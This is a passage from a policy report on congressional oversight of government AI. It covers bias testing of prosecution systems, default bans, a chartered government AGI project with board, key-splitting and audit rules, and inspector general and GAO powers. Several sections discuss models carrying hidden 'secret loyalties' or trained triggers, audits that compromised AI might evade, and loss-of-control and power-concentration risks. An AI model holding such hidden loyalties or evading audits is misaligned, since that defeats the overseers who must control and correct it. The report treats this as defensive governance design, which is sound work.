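A model can infer politics from an address, a donation or a magazine subscription, so removing party membership from the data would not make the system neutral. Similarly, the Internal Revenue Service does not record race, but in 2023 researchers estimated that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Upturn, which campaigns for civil rights in technology, pointed out that testing had also found ways to reduce the disparity in the models that select people for audit. Examiners could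 adapt this testing to look for partisan targeting.

Testers could start with pairs of invented case files that are identical except for signs of the suspect's party. Suppose they run 2,000 pairs and the system treats the two files differently in 200 of them, recommending prosecution of only the Democrat in 130 and only the Republican in 70. A neutral system would split those 200 roughly evenly, and the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is below 1 in 10,000. Some pairs should include the names of real candidates, donors and journalists, in case someone has trained the model to react to particular people.

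Invented files may not resemble real ones, so examiners also need to study real results. In states where voters register by party, outside researchers could match the people the system flagged against voter rolls and give the department only the totals. A difference in the totals wouldn't prove bias, since the parties' supporters differ in age, income and occupation. Comparing how often investigators confirm a crime in each group would help. If they confirm one for 60% of the Republicans flagged but only 30% of the Democrats, the system is probably accusing Democrats on weaker evidence.

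A system can pass all these tests and still be partisan if officials choose the offences to suit themselves. They might have it search migrant charities for immigration offences but never check gun dealers for illegal sales. Only the instructions and the list of offences would show this, so Congress should require officials to disclose both at the start and whenever either changes.

### How the default changes the votes

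If the law permits a use of AI or doesn't mention it, opponents have to pass a new law to stop it. If the president vetoes the bill, overriding him takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators at full attendance. He can therefore keep the system with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

Under a default ban, the president needs Congress to approve a new system before it can be deployed. He needs the votes of 218 representatives and a majority of the Senate, where most bills first need 60 votes to end debate. Greenberg Traurig records that when senators tried to take up the defence bill in July 2026, the attempt failed even though they voted 50 to 46 in favour. The president's opponents can therefore stop a new system with 218 representatives or 41 senators.

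The Congress elected in November 2026 shows how much this matters. Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 (KSL, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). They have at least 259 House seats, and Republicans have at least 173 (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). Three House seats were still undecided on 2 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). Minnesota expected to certify a recount on 8 December, and two Louisiana districts were to hold runoffs on 12 December.

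| | Stopping a permitted use over a veto | Approving a use under a default ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who must find the votes | Opponents of the system | The president |
| House votes needed | 290 | 218 |
| Senate votes needed | 67 | Usually 60 to end debate, then a majority |
| Extra House votes needed in 2027 | 28 to 31 Republicans | 42 to 45 Democrats |
| Extra Senate votes needed in 2027 | 11 Republicans | 16 Democrats |

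The House ranges depend on the three open seats, and the last two rows assume that each party votes as a bloc. If the parties do, this Congress could not stop a permitted system, and the president could not get a banned one approved. Trump has said that he will return Democratic bills with "a nice stamp veto", according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Lawyer up’: Democrats seize Congress, plot ways to rein in Trump*.

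A veto has blocked Congress in this way before. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the southern border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution, the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him, and the emergency continued.

A default ban would also give the president a reason to disclose information. In his November contractor order, Trump claims that Congress may request facts only to help it legislate, and only if it stays out of "core Executive functions", according to The Irish Times' *Democrats signal plan to investigate corruption claims against Trump administration*. A president who needs Congress to approve a system could still withhold its test results, but members could vote no without spending two years in court.

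Congress has to enact the ban first, and Trump could veto that too. Supporters could put it in the yearly defence bill, which presidents find hard to reject. When Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, the House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. The bill might lose some of that support if it included an AI ban. Congress could also have the ban take effect on 20 January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Neither party knows who will be president then, so both have some reason to want the protection, but the ban wouldn't bind officials for the next two years.

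### Why one chamber cannot decide

The Senate confirms cabinet secretaries without the House, but a statute cannot give one chamber similar power to approve or veto AI systems. The Supreme Court ruled out such an arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The immigration service had allowed Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, to remain in the country. A statute let either chamber of Congress reverse such decisions, and in December 1975 the House alone passed a resolution reversing this one.

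The Court held, seven to two, that the House had acted unconstitutionally. The House's resolution changed a person's legal rights, and Congress can do that only by passing a law, which requires both chambers to agree on a text and present it to the president. Two weeks later the Court also rejected vetoes passed by both chambers but not presented to the president.

The same reasoning applies to approvals, because a House resolution that made an illegal deployment legal would change what officials may lawfully do. The Constitution makes an exception for Senate confirmation of officers, but an AI system is not an officer. O'Keefe's procedure avoids the problem because each approval is an ordinary law, which the president will presumably sign since he asked for it.

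A badly drafted approval requirement could leave the executive with more power than Congress intended. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down a one-chamber veto but left in place the executive's power to suspend deportations. If Congress authorized an AI system subject to the same kind of veto, a court might likewise strike down the veto and keep the authorization. A clause that let a committee approve model updates would be just as vulnerable.

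Congress may, however, change its own voting rules. It could guarantee every proposal a vote within 60 days and limit debate in the Senate, as it has done for trade agreements. That would stop a minority of senators from blocking a useful system, but it would also let a president whose party controls both chambers win approval without any votes from the other party.

### Who would advise Congress

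Few members of Congress could judge the prosecution system's test results by themselves. O'Keefe therefore proposes a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO) with its own experts, staff with security clearances and secure computers. It would check evaluations done by agencies and outside testers, run some of its own and let members try out prototypes. He does not want Congress to depend on an executive body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because the president controls it. CAIRO could advise on updates but not authorise them, since the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress cannot give executive tasks to an official it can remove.

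Congress created an expert body of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. The office produced about 750 studies before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised a single nonpartisan staff. Its studies often took more than a year, which was tolerable for a general survey of a technology, but CAIRO would have to finish its work before a vote on a particular system.

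OTA could embarrass an administration. In 1984 it published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later signed the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. He concluded that a near-perfect missile defence in space was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. The Pentagon demanded that OTA withdraw the paper, and OTA refused after outside experts had reviewed it. The Republicans who closed the office in 1995 called it slow and said other bodies did the same work.

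O'Keefe would organise CAIRO differently, with separate majority and minority staffs and a smaller shared group. The majority would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share. This might help the office survive a change of control, because each party would lose its own advisers by closing it. The split could also produce two rival reports on every system. To limit that risk, the shared staff could run the tests and publish one set of results for the party staffs to debate.

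*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that existing support agencies, including the GAO, could build AI tools that make complex records quicker to examine. Such tools could compare an agency's proposal with its logs and contracts. But the paper warns that AI cannot make legislators oversee an agency if they don't want to.

### Objections

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to O'Keefe by early December 2026. In May 2026, he and two colleagues published a research agenda in Lawfare that still lists congressional approval of individual systems as an open question. He regards gridlock as perhaps the strongest objection, and it is a serious one. The 118th Congress passed 274 laws in two years. If one in twenty of the 3,611 AI uses in the federal inventory needed approval, Congress would face about 180 proposals. It could combine them in a yearly bill, but members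 might then accept a dangerous system to get a useful one.

O'Keefe answers that early Congresses controlled details as small as the number of troops and their daily rations. That precedent comes from a tiny government and doesn't show that a modern Congress could keep up. His better argument is that Congress can keep the list of Protected Use Cases short. While a prosecution system waits for approval, human investigators carry on as before and some crimes go undetected. That is a real loss, but Congress can correct it later more easily than it can undo a wave of politically directed prosecutions.

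The Cato Institute prefers general limits: clear rules on how agencies may use data, an end to bulk purchases from brokers, and warrants where the Constitution calls for them. These rules apply to every system without a separate vote on each, and Congress should want them in any case. But they would do little about a system that picks its targets from data the government lawfully holds. The Revolving Door Project reports that the GAO found the White House budget office's AI guidance failed to adequately address eight of ten privacy problems, and lists data aggregation among the main concerns.

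A Congress controlled by the opposition might reject a good system to deny the president a success, and one controlled by the president's party might approve a dangerous system without reading the test results. Before the 2026 election, Republicans held the House and 53 Senate seats, so Trump would have needed only seven Democratic senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate. A majority can also abolish the 60-vote rule, which the Constitution does not require. Prior approval is therefore weakest when one party controls the presidency and both chambers, which is also when a president has the best chance of entrenching his power.

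Some secrets would probably leak if hundreds of members and their staff could read a proposal. Criminals could learn which transactions attract attention, and foreign intelligence services could learn what an intelligence agency's system can detect. Congress can put detection methods and test questions in a classified annex, but the system's purpose, data sources and permitted targets should stay public. Otherwise voters would know as little about what Congress had approved as they did in 2003.

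Emergencies need a quicker procedure. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that officials notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for offensive use. The body could then question the people who reviewed the decision. Officials could act at once, and the notice alone would not stop them. The paper found that at most one of six national oversight bodies could lawfully receive such a notice today, so a statute would have to create the right to receive it.

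Congress could combine that notice with a strict emergency exception. Officials could respond to a specific threat, such as an attack on the power grid, with a system that had already passed its tests, but the permission should lapse within days, like any other waiver. The exception should not cover protests, elections or prosecuting unrelated crimes that officials discover while using the system.

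The exemption for testing is the easiest part of the ban to abuse. O'Keefe calls defining it "a manageable legislative drafting task", but an agency could run a "pilot" for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003) raised the question of how Congress should monitor DARPA's work with possible users in law enforcement. The law should treat a system as deployed once its output reaches anyone who can investigate, charge, detain or target a real person. Agencies could do most testing on closed cases and invented files. A trial on live data produces a list of real suspects, which the testers should keep from investigators and delete afterwards.

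The law should also limit how many people can use a test system and for how long. A committee should be suspicious if an agency keeps renewing a pilot, adds field offices to it or gives it a new name. It should also ask questions when investigators cannot explain in court how they first came to suspect someone.

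## How to charter a government AGI project

A government artificial general intelligence (AGI) project is a programme owned or directed by the state to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The United States had not announced one by early December 2026. Approving one system at a time suits a government that buys its AI from companies, but a government that built its own frontier models would also decide what to train, who could use the result and whether anyone else could compete. Congress would have to settle those questions in a charter, the statute that creates, funds and limits the project.

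### Proposals and existing programmes

The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). The commission suggested multi-year contracts for AI and data-centre companies and a high priority for their supplies, but did not suggest who should control the resulting AI. Congress has not set up the programme.

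A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), creates a platform that lets scientists use AI on the government's datasets, though it calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy (2025), which runs the mission, wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. By August 2026 the mission was a $5 billion initiative that had funded nearly 300 research projects, including a Yale laboratory's work on AI-designed genomes, according to *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026).

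Genesis is therefore a research programme. It would become an AGI project if the department began training general-purpose models at the frontier and kept control of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A committee should watch for large purchases of AI chips that no scientist has asked for, and for orders that give the government first claim on computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the president might use the Defense Production Act to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would have much the same effect as nationalization, though lawyers dispute whether the act allows the president to do this.

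Newer plans would not create a government AGI project either. The Pentagon committee on advanced AI that Congress created in the NDAA for 2026 only studies the technology and writes policy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

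### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak, but very few members of Congress knew what it was for. The first money came from funds that President Roosevelt could spend at his discretion. Later funding came from the Army's budget, under general headings such as "Expediting Production".

By early 1944 the Manhattan Project needed too much money for the Army to hide it from the congressional leaders who managed spending bills. In February Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who led the government's scientific research, told the Speaker of the House and the two party leaders about the bomb. The House leaders agreed to get the money through without questions. Stimson and his colleagues briefed four senators in June. Most other members voted for the budget without knowing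 that it paid for an atomic weapon.

Senator Harry Truman nearly found out on his own. He chaired a committee investigating waste in war production, and its staff had noticed a huge plant in Washington State. Stimson called him in June 1943 and asked him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed. He learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945.

Stimson had good reason for secrecy while Germany might have been building a bomb. But the secrecy kept more from Congress than from Soviet intelligence, which received detailed reports from spies inside the project. The legislators who knew about the project could have cut off its funding, but they had no experts to consult and no part in deciding how to use the weapon.

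Officials could similarly hide an AGI project's purpose inside a large contract for cloud computing. The charter should therefore give the project a single named appropriation, publish the total and forbid officials to spend any other money on it. Officials who then paid for a training run from another account would risk breaking the Antideficiency Act.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war, many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against military control of atomic energy. Some founded the Federation of American Scientists, which Forethought credits with supporting the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave the bomb programme to a commission of five civilians, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, no more than five of each nine from the same party.

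The committee had unusual powers. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", so members did not need to know what to ask for. The committee drafted atomic legislation for both chambers, and its cleared staff could read secret documents. From 1963, the commission needed a yearly authorisation bill from the committee to cover all its spending.

This kind of access could change policy. In late 1960 committee members toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons with very little American protection. At one base a lone sentry guarded bombs mounted on allied aircraft. Their report helped persuade the Kennedy administration to fit the weapons with coded locks, so that troops could not arm them without a code from their superiors.

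Critics nevertheless thought the committee had become the programme's advocate. Its members tended to believe in atomic energy or to represent places with laboratories. Some stayed for decades, such as Chet Holifield of California, who served from 1946 to 1974. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build a hydrogen bomb against the advice of the commission's scientific advisers. The committee also backed a nuclear-powered aircraft, on which the government spent about $1 billion before Kennedy cancelled it in 1961.

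In a 1963 book, Harold Green, a former commission lawyer, and Alan Rosenthal argued that the committee had taken over much of the executive's job. The committee watched the commission closely, but mostly to make it build more and faster. People worried about reactor safety could not take their complaints to any other body in Congress with the same authority. In 1974 Congress split up the commission, partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977.

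### One project or several

Before writing a charter, legislators should decide whether they want a national project at all, and whether it should replace private developers or work alongside them. Supporters of a single project argue first that it would be easier to secure because it has fewer sites to guard. Without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights, according to a RAND study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. But the government could also help several companies protect their weights, and a merged project might employ as many people as the companies did, any of whom could be a spy.

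The second argument is that a single project would have less reason to rush. Competing developers have reasons to cut testing short, while a single project could set one stopping rule without fearing that a domestic rival would ignore it. It might also take fewer risks. If each of five developers had an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%. But the real risks are not independent, since developers copy one another's methods, and a single project in a hurry could take as many chances as five cautious ones.

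Nobody knows whether merging American projects would slow the race with China. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) write that a bigger American lead might let the United States relax, or might make China accelerate. They call the overall effect of centralising very unclear, but guess that it would be harmful because it would concentrate power.

Their concern is strongest when it comes to detecting abuse. Outside auditors with weaker AI might miss a secret loyalty, and Forethought's coup report adds that a single project's own audit would be unreliable too, because the AI systems doing the audit might share the loyalty. With several developers of similar strength, one company's systems could monitor another's. If a government depended on one project, any hidden flaw in that project's AI would also be present in its army, ministries and police. Having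 several developers protects against these problems only if nobody directs them all, and a president with enough shares, contracts and export controls might be able to do so.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, disputes the case for racing to build superintelligence made by people such as Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States had to get it first. Katzke and Futerman accept that it would give this advantage, but they argue that this is a reason not to race. Such a large advantage would give China a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of such a powerful system would threaten the country that built it. And if Americans did keep control, the few people in charge would have an advantage over their fellow citizens as well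 as over foreign armies.

The paper compares the situation to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, enough trust makes restraint the better choice, and governments can estimate how much they need. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both sides at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. Restraint is then its better choice only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other side will hold back too, and inspections could provide that confidence.

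Advocates of a race think it naive to expect China to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This is the weakest part of their argument, because American forces already use versions of the same models companies sell to the public, and training a civilian model takes the same chips as training a military one. However, the paper's warning about domestic power does not depend on inspections, and the advocates have no comparable answer to it.

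The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, also opposes a national race. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher rate an American national project as high risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, but low for misuse by outsiders. They rate today's lightly regulated industry as high risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium for war and lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are judgements, but they show the trade-off in a single project, which keeps dangerous AI from terrorists by putting it in the hands of a few officials. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that scattered development may make safety standards harder to coordinate.

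Congress can get much of the security benefit of a single project by helping several developers guard their model weights and holding them to the same stopping rules. If it still wants one project, it could limit that project to training the underlying models and bar it from using them for lobbying, intelligence or military work. Separate organisations would adapt the models and sell access.

### Who appoints and removes the board

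Hastings-Woodhouse offers the fullest design for a government AGI project, based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The design mainly addresses accidents and loss of control, and does not cover concentration of power. Its board would judge whether a model was technically safe, so it might approve a model that reliably obeyed a president planning a coup. A charter needs the same institutions, but their purpose should include preventing concentration of power.

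The board would have five members and legal power to stop the project. The proposed models are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates each body's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The safety board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department must answer but may reject. An AGI board would need binding power, like the commission's power over reactors.

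Longer terms would also limit how many members one president could choose. Members of both nuclear bodies serve five years, so if one seat falls vacant each year, a president fills four of the five in a single term. With ten-year terms ending two years apart, he would fill only two. If major decisions required four votes, he would then need the support of at least two members whom earlier presidents had chosen. A president who served eight years could still fill four seats.

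Fixed terms do little to protect board members if the president can dismiss them at will. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a nuclear regulatory commissioner, Christopher Hanson, and the Supreme Court that year let him remove members of several other independent boards while they challenged their dismissals. A charter should therefore work even if the courts give board members no protection. It could bar any new training run or deployment unless at least four Senate-confirmed members are in office, not counting acting members. A president who fired two sceptics would then be unable to start new training runs or deployments until the Senate confirmed their successors.

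This clause prevents a purge from speeding the project up, but it would not help much against a president whose allies control the Senate. He could replace the whole board within weeks. The charter could slow him down by barring new members from voting on major decisions for their first 90 days, which would give Congress, the courts and the press time to react.

### Who may use or alter the models

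No single person should be able to train, change and deploy a model. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work. Someone who wanted to insert a secret loyalty would then need accomplices in several teams. The charter should require at least two people to review every change to the training code.

The project should also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it with several institutions. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and even a tiny change to the weights produces a different code. Inspectors can compare the fingerprint of a model in use with the one on file. A match shows that nobody has altered the model since approval. It would not reveal a secret loyalty that the model already had when it was approved, so the charter should also require audits.

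Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president stop a training run at once. That power is fairly safe in one person's hands, unlike the power to alter a model. The charter should forbid anyone, including the president, from removing a model's legal safeguards or using it for a party, a campaign or an investigation of political opponents. A statutory ban would make an order to do any of these things illegal, no matter who received it. If the charter only let the director refuse such an order, the president could replace the director with someone more obedient.

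Exclusive access to superhuman advice is dangerous even when the model follows the law. Forethought would share strategic abilities widely, give cyber abilities first to those who defend critical systems, and have several government bodies supervise military abilities without sharing them widely. The charter could guarantee Congress's technical staff, the courts and the leaders of both parties access to a model as capable as the president's, starting on the same day the president gets access. They could query it from a secure site without holding the weights. More users would mean more leaks, and members of Congress would be tempted to use the model in their own campaigns, so the project should log their use too.

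### What needs several institutions' consent

Nuclear command is a poor model for these decisions. The president alone can order a nuclear launch, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit that power, as Gibbons (2026) explains in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Supporters defend sole authority because a president might have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. Few decisions about training or altering an AI model are that urgent.

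A charter can make a project easy to halt and hard to expand. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff halt a training run through a duty officer, though longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. Restarting would require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its next use. The table combines her checkpoints with limits on officials.

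| Decision | Who must agree | What the clause prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training | The president, the board or any member of technical staff | A danger growing while people wait for permission |
| Resume after a long pause | Four of five board members | Leaders overruling a warning to meet a deadline |
| Train a much larger model | Four of five board members, after 30 days' notice to Congress | A secret jump in ability |
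| Let a new model do AI research | Four of five board members, after an outside audit | A compromised model building its successor |
| Connect a model to weapons or police systems | Congress, by statute | Officials turning a research project into a private force |
| Use a model to investigate a person in the United States | A judge, case by case | Searches for political opponents |

The Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* bars Congress from giving one of its committees a veto over the project. Congress can require the project to give notice and wait before acting, which leaves time to pass a law or cut off money. The most dangerous steps should require a new statute authorizing them, so that the president cannot go ahead by vetoing Congress's objection.

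Technology can enforce some of these rules. The project could encrypt its stored weights and divide the key among five office-holders so that any three can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. The president and one ally could not then unlock a stored model. But operators must decrypt a model to run it and might copy it then, so the project also needs strict control of the machines.

Foreign governments could also hold some of the power. In the 1943 Quebec Agreement, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Leaders kept the agreement secret from Congress, which was still unaware of it when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and cut Britain off from most atomic information. Any similar promise about AI should go to Congress before it takes effect.

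Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving the United States 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, while major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could therefore make most decisions alone and block any major one, but to pass a major one it would need at least another 15 percentage points from its partners. The founding members would share access to switches that shut down the data centres. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists two main aims, including keeping the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Whether the plan would do this depends on which decisions count as major. If changing a model's loyalties or using it within the United States needed only a simple majority, the partners could not block it.

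### What the legislature sees

The charter should copy the duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" and list what it covers: training plans, test results, changes to a model's instructions, every refusal that officials overrode, and every use inside the United States. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the project's leaders each quarter, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a dangerous ability appears. Those reports should go to Congress at the same time so that the leaders can't soften them first.

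Senators Ben Ray Luján and Ruben Gallego separately asked Senate leaders in September 2026 for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). By late November, Senate Democrats were debating how to move quickly on AI in the next Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Luján's committee would coordinate the work of existing committees, not replace them. This would avoid the monopoly that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had, though his letter did not define the new committee's membership or jurisdiction in detail.

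To keep a new committee from becoming an advocate for the project, Congress could send every report to a second committee with different interests, such as the judiciary committee, and limit how long members serve. But term limits can leave members too little time to build expertise. The Senate's intelligence committee had an eight-year limit from 1976 until 2004, when senators dropped it after the 9/11 Commission made this argument. Staggered eight-year terms with a permanent expert staff would be a reasonable compromise for AI. A committee has probably become too close to the project if it hears only from project staff and its reports mostly ask for more money.

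### Outside audit and expiry

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, because ordinary inspectors rarely understand frontier AI. She would also separate the people who estimate risk from those who manage it, so that managers cannot adjust the estimate to suit their plans. At least one auditor should come from outside the executive. The charter should guarantee auditors access to the weights, training data and code, and the right to report to Congress without the director's approval.

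A sunset clause ends the project on a set date unless Congress renews it, so the president needs a majority in Congress to continue, as he would under prior approval. A three-year term would give at least one of every two consecutive Congresses a chance to change the rules. The expiry date should not fall between an election and an inauguration.

The sunset clause has to specify what expires. If the whole charter lapsed, the president might keep the models and claim that no rules applied to them. The project's money and its permission to train and use models should end, while the prohibitions stay in force. The director would then have to seal the weights under the divided key. A lapse could still harm the country if its defences depended on the project, and a president could exploit that to demand renewal on his terms. Congress could allow defensive systems to run unchanged for six months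 while agencies found replacements.

### The transfer of power after an election

A president who has lost an election, or cannot run again, still controls the executive branch until 20 January, which will be 74 days after the 2028 election. In that time, he could delete records of misuse, look for ways to stay in office, or train a model to favour his party.

The charter should freeze the models' instructions, safeguards and permissions from election day. Urgent security repairs could continue if the board approved them and told both parties. The project would also have to copy its logs and fingerprints to an archive outside the president's control before the polls opened.

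The incoming president's team needs access to the project before the inauguration, and the outgoing administration must not be able to withhold it by disputing the result. In 2020 the head of the General Services Administration waited until 23 November to release transition resources to Joe Biden's team. Congress changed the law in 2022 so that both candidates can receive help if neither has conceded within five days of the election. An AGI charter could likewise let cleared observers from both campaigns into the project until the result is settled.

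Every credential that depends on the outgoing president's authority should expire automatically at noon on 20 January. The board could issue new ones only to the person who holds the office under the Constitution and the electoral count in Congress. If the presidency was still in dispute, systems that defend networks would keep running, but nobody could give the models new tasks. The new administration should choose its own auditors to check for hidden loyalties before it relies on anything it inherited.

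## How inspectors and auditors can check what was done

A statute or charter can forbid officials to misuse an AI system, but someone has to examine what the system did to find out whether they obeyed. In the United States, this is mostly the job of inspectors general, who work inside the agencies, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Both can see much that the public cannot, but they differ in who can dismiss them and in the limits of their access.

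### What inspectors general may demand

The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles an inspector general to all the agency's records, which would include its AI logs and contracts. Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from contractors. Most cannot force a contractor's employees to testify, but the Defense Department's can. Inspectors general report to the head of their agency and to Congress. If one finds a particularly serious problem, the agency's head has seven days to send the report to Congress.

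An agency's head normally cannot stop an audit, but the exceptions cover the departments where officials could do the most harm with AI. The secretary of defense can block an audit that needs access to operational plans or intelligence matters if he judges this necessary for national security. The attorney general, the secretary of homeland security and the director of the CIA have similar powers. Congress must be notified when any of them blocks an audit, and if the audit concerned an AI programme, the committee that receives the notice should ask what the audit would have examined.

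The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General has examined how the department governs AI. Its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* lists one recommendation as "closed", meaning that inspectors had verified the fix, and another as "resolved", meaning only that managers had agreed to or proposed action. Committees should not assume that a "resolved" recommendation has been carried out. The inspectors asked for the department's comments by 13 February 2025, by which time President Trump had dismissed the inspector general.

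### The dismissals of January 2025

The president appoints the inspectors general of the largest agencies, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them. He must give Congress 30 days' notice, and since 2022 the law has also required detailed reasons for each dismissal. On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others by email, without notice and with no explanation beyond "changing priorities".

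Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. She refused to reinstate anyone, reasoning that Trump could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice rule therefore gives Congress a warning but does little to protect an inspector's job. A committee can use the 30 days to interview the inspector and ask for unfinished reports. It loses that chance if the president skips the notice, and the ruling came eight months after the dismissals, too late to restore it.

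A president can also weaken inspectors without dismissing them. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that coordinates inspectors general, and several of their public websites went offline. Overseers should watch for posts that stay vacant and acting inspectors who come from the agency's own leadership.

### Trump v. Slaughter and independent overseers

Members of some commissions used to be better protected from dismissal than inspectors general. A president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the Court left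 nothing of the 1935 precedent for such commissions except an observation about an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

Chief Justice John Roberts based the constitutional case for the president's power to remove officials partly on accountability. He wrote that officials who use the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer to the voters, in a passage quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The argument has some force for AI. If an independent board blocked a system that a president had promised to deploy, voters who objected could not remove the board and could only punish a president who had not made the decision.

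Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution obliges the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and that the majority had turned this duty into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws". Her objection is strongest where the official's job is to find out whether the president's own staff broke the law, because the president could dismiss whoever was about to report it. Roberts's reasoning justifies control over officials who make policy much better than control over officials who report facts, because voters cannot punish a president for something they never hear about. But the Court's exception depends on whether an agency exercises executive power, and an inspector general who issues subpoenas and investigates crimes for a department probably does.

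A board that could license models or shut down an agency's AI would exercise executive power too. After the ruling, the president could dismiss its members at will, even if its statute protected them. Limiting how many members may come from one party would not help much, since he could dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. The rule proposed above for a government AGI project, which bars new training runs unless four confirmed members are in office, is more likely to survive because it does not stop him from dismissing anyone. Texas Public Radio reports that the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve stay in office while her case continues. A new AI board could not count on the same treatment.

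Congress could instead put the overseer outside the executive. But a 1986 ruling about the head of GAO held that Congress cannot give executive tasks to an official it can remove. Such an overseer could inspect a system and publish its findings, but could not order anyone to switch the system off. Congress can partly solve this by writing the consequence into law, for example by making permission to run a system lapse if the agency fails to deliver its logs by a fixed date. A judge, whom the president cannot dismiss, could then enforce the deadline if someone was able to bring a case.

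### What GAO may demand

The Comptroller General runs GAO for a single 15-year term. The president appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent but cannot dismiss them. Congress can remove them by impeachment, or by a joint resolution for reasons such as neglect of duty. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, which allowed Trump to nominate a successor. Congress also sets GAO's budget. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting it by almost half, but Congress did not agree to the cut.

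Agencies must give GAO records about their activities and spending. If one refuses, GAO can demand the records in writing and eventually sue, though it very rarely does. In 2002 it asked a court for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, but the judge held that the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, had no standing to sue, and GAO did not appeal. Congress passed a law in 2017 to confirm that GAO may go to court. GAO can also subpoena a contractor for records that a law or contract entitles it to see, so the government's contracts with AI companies should explicitly grant that right.

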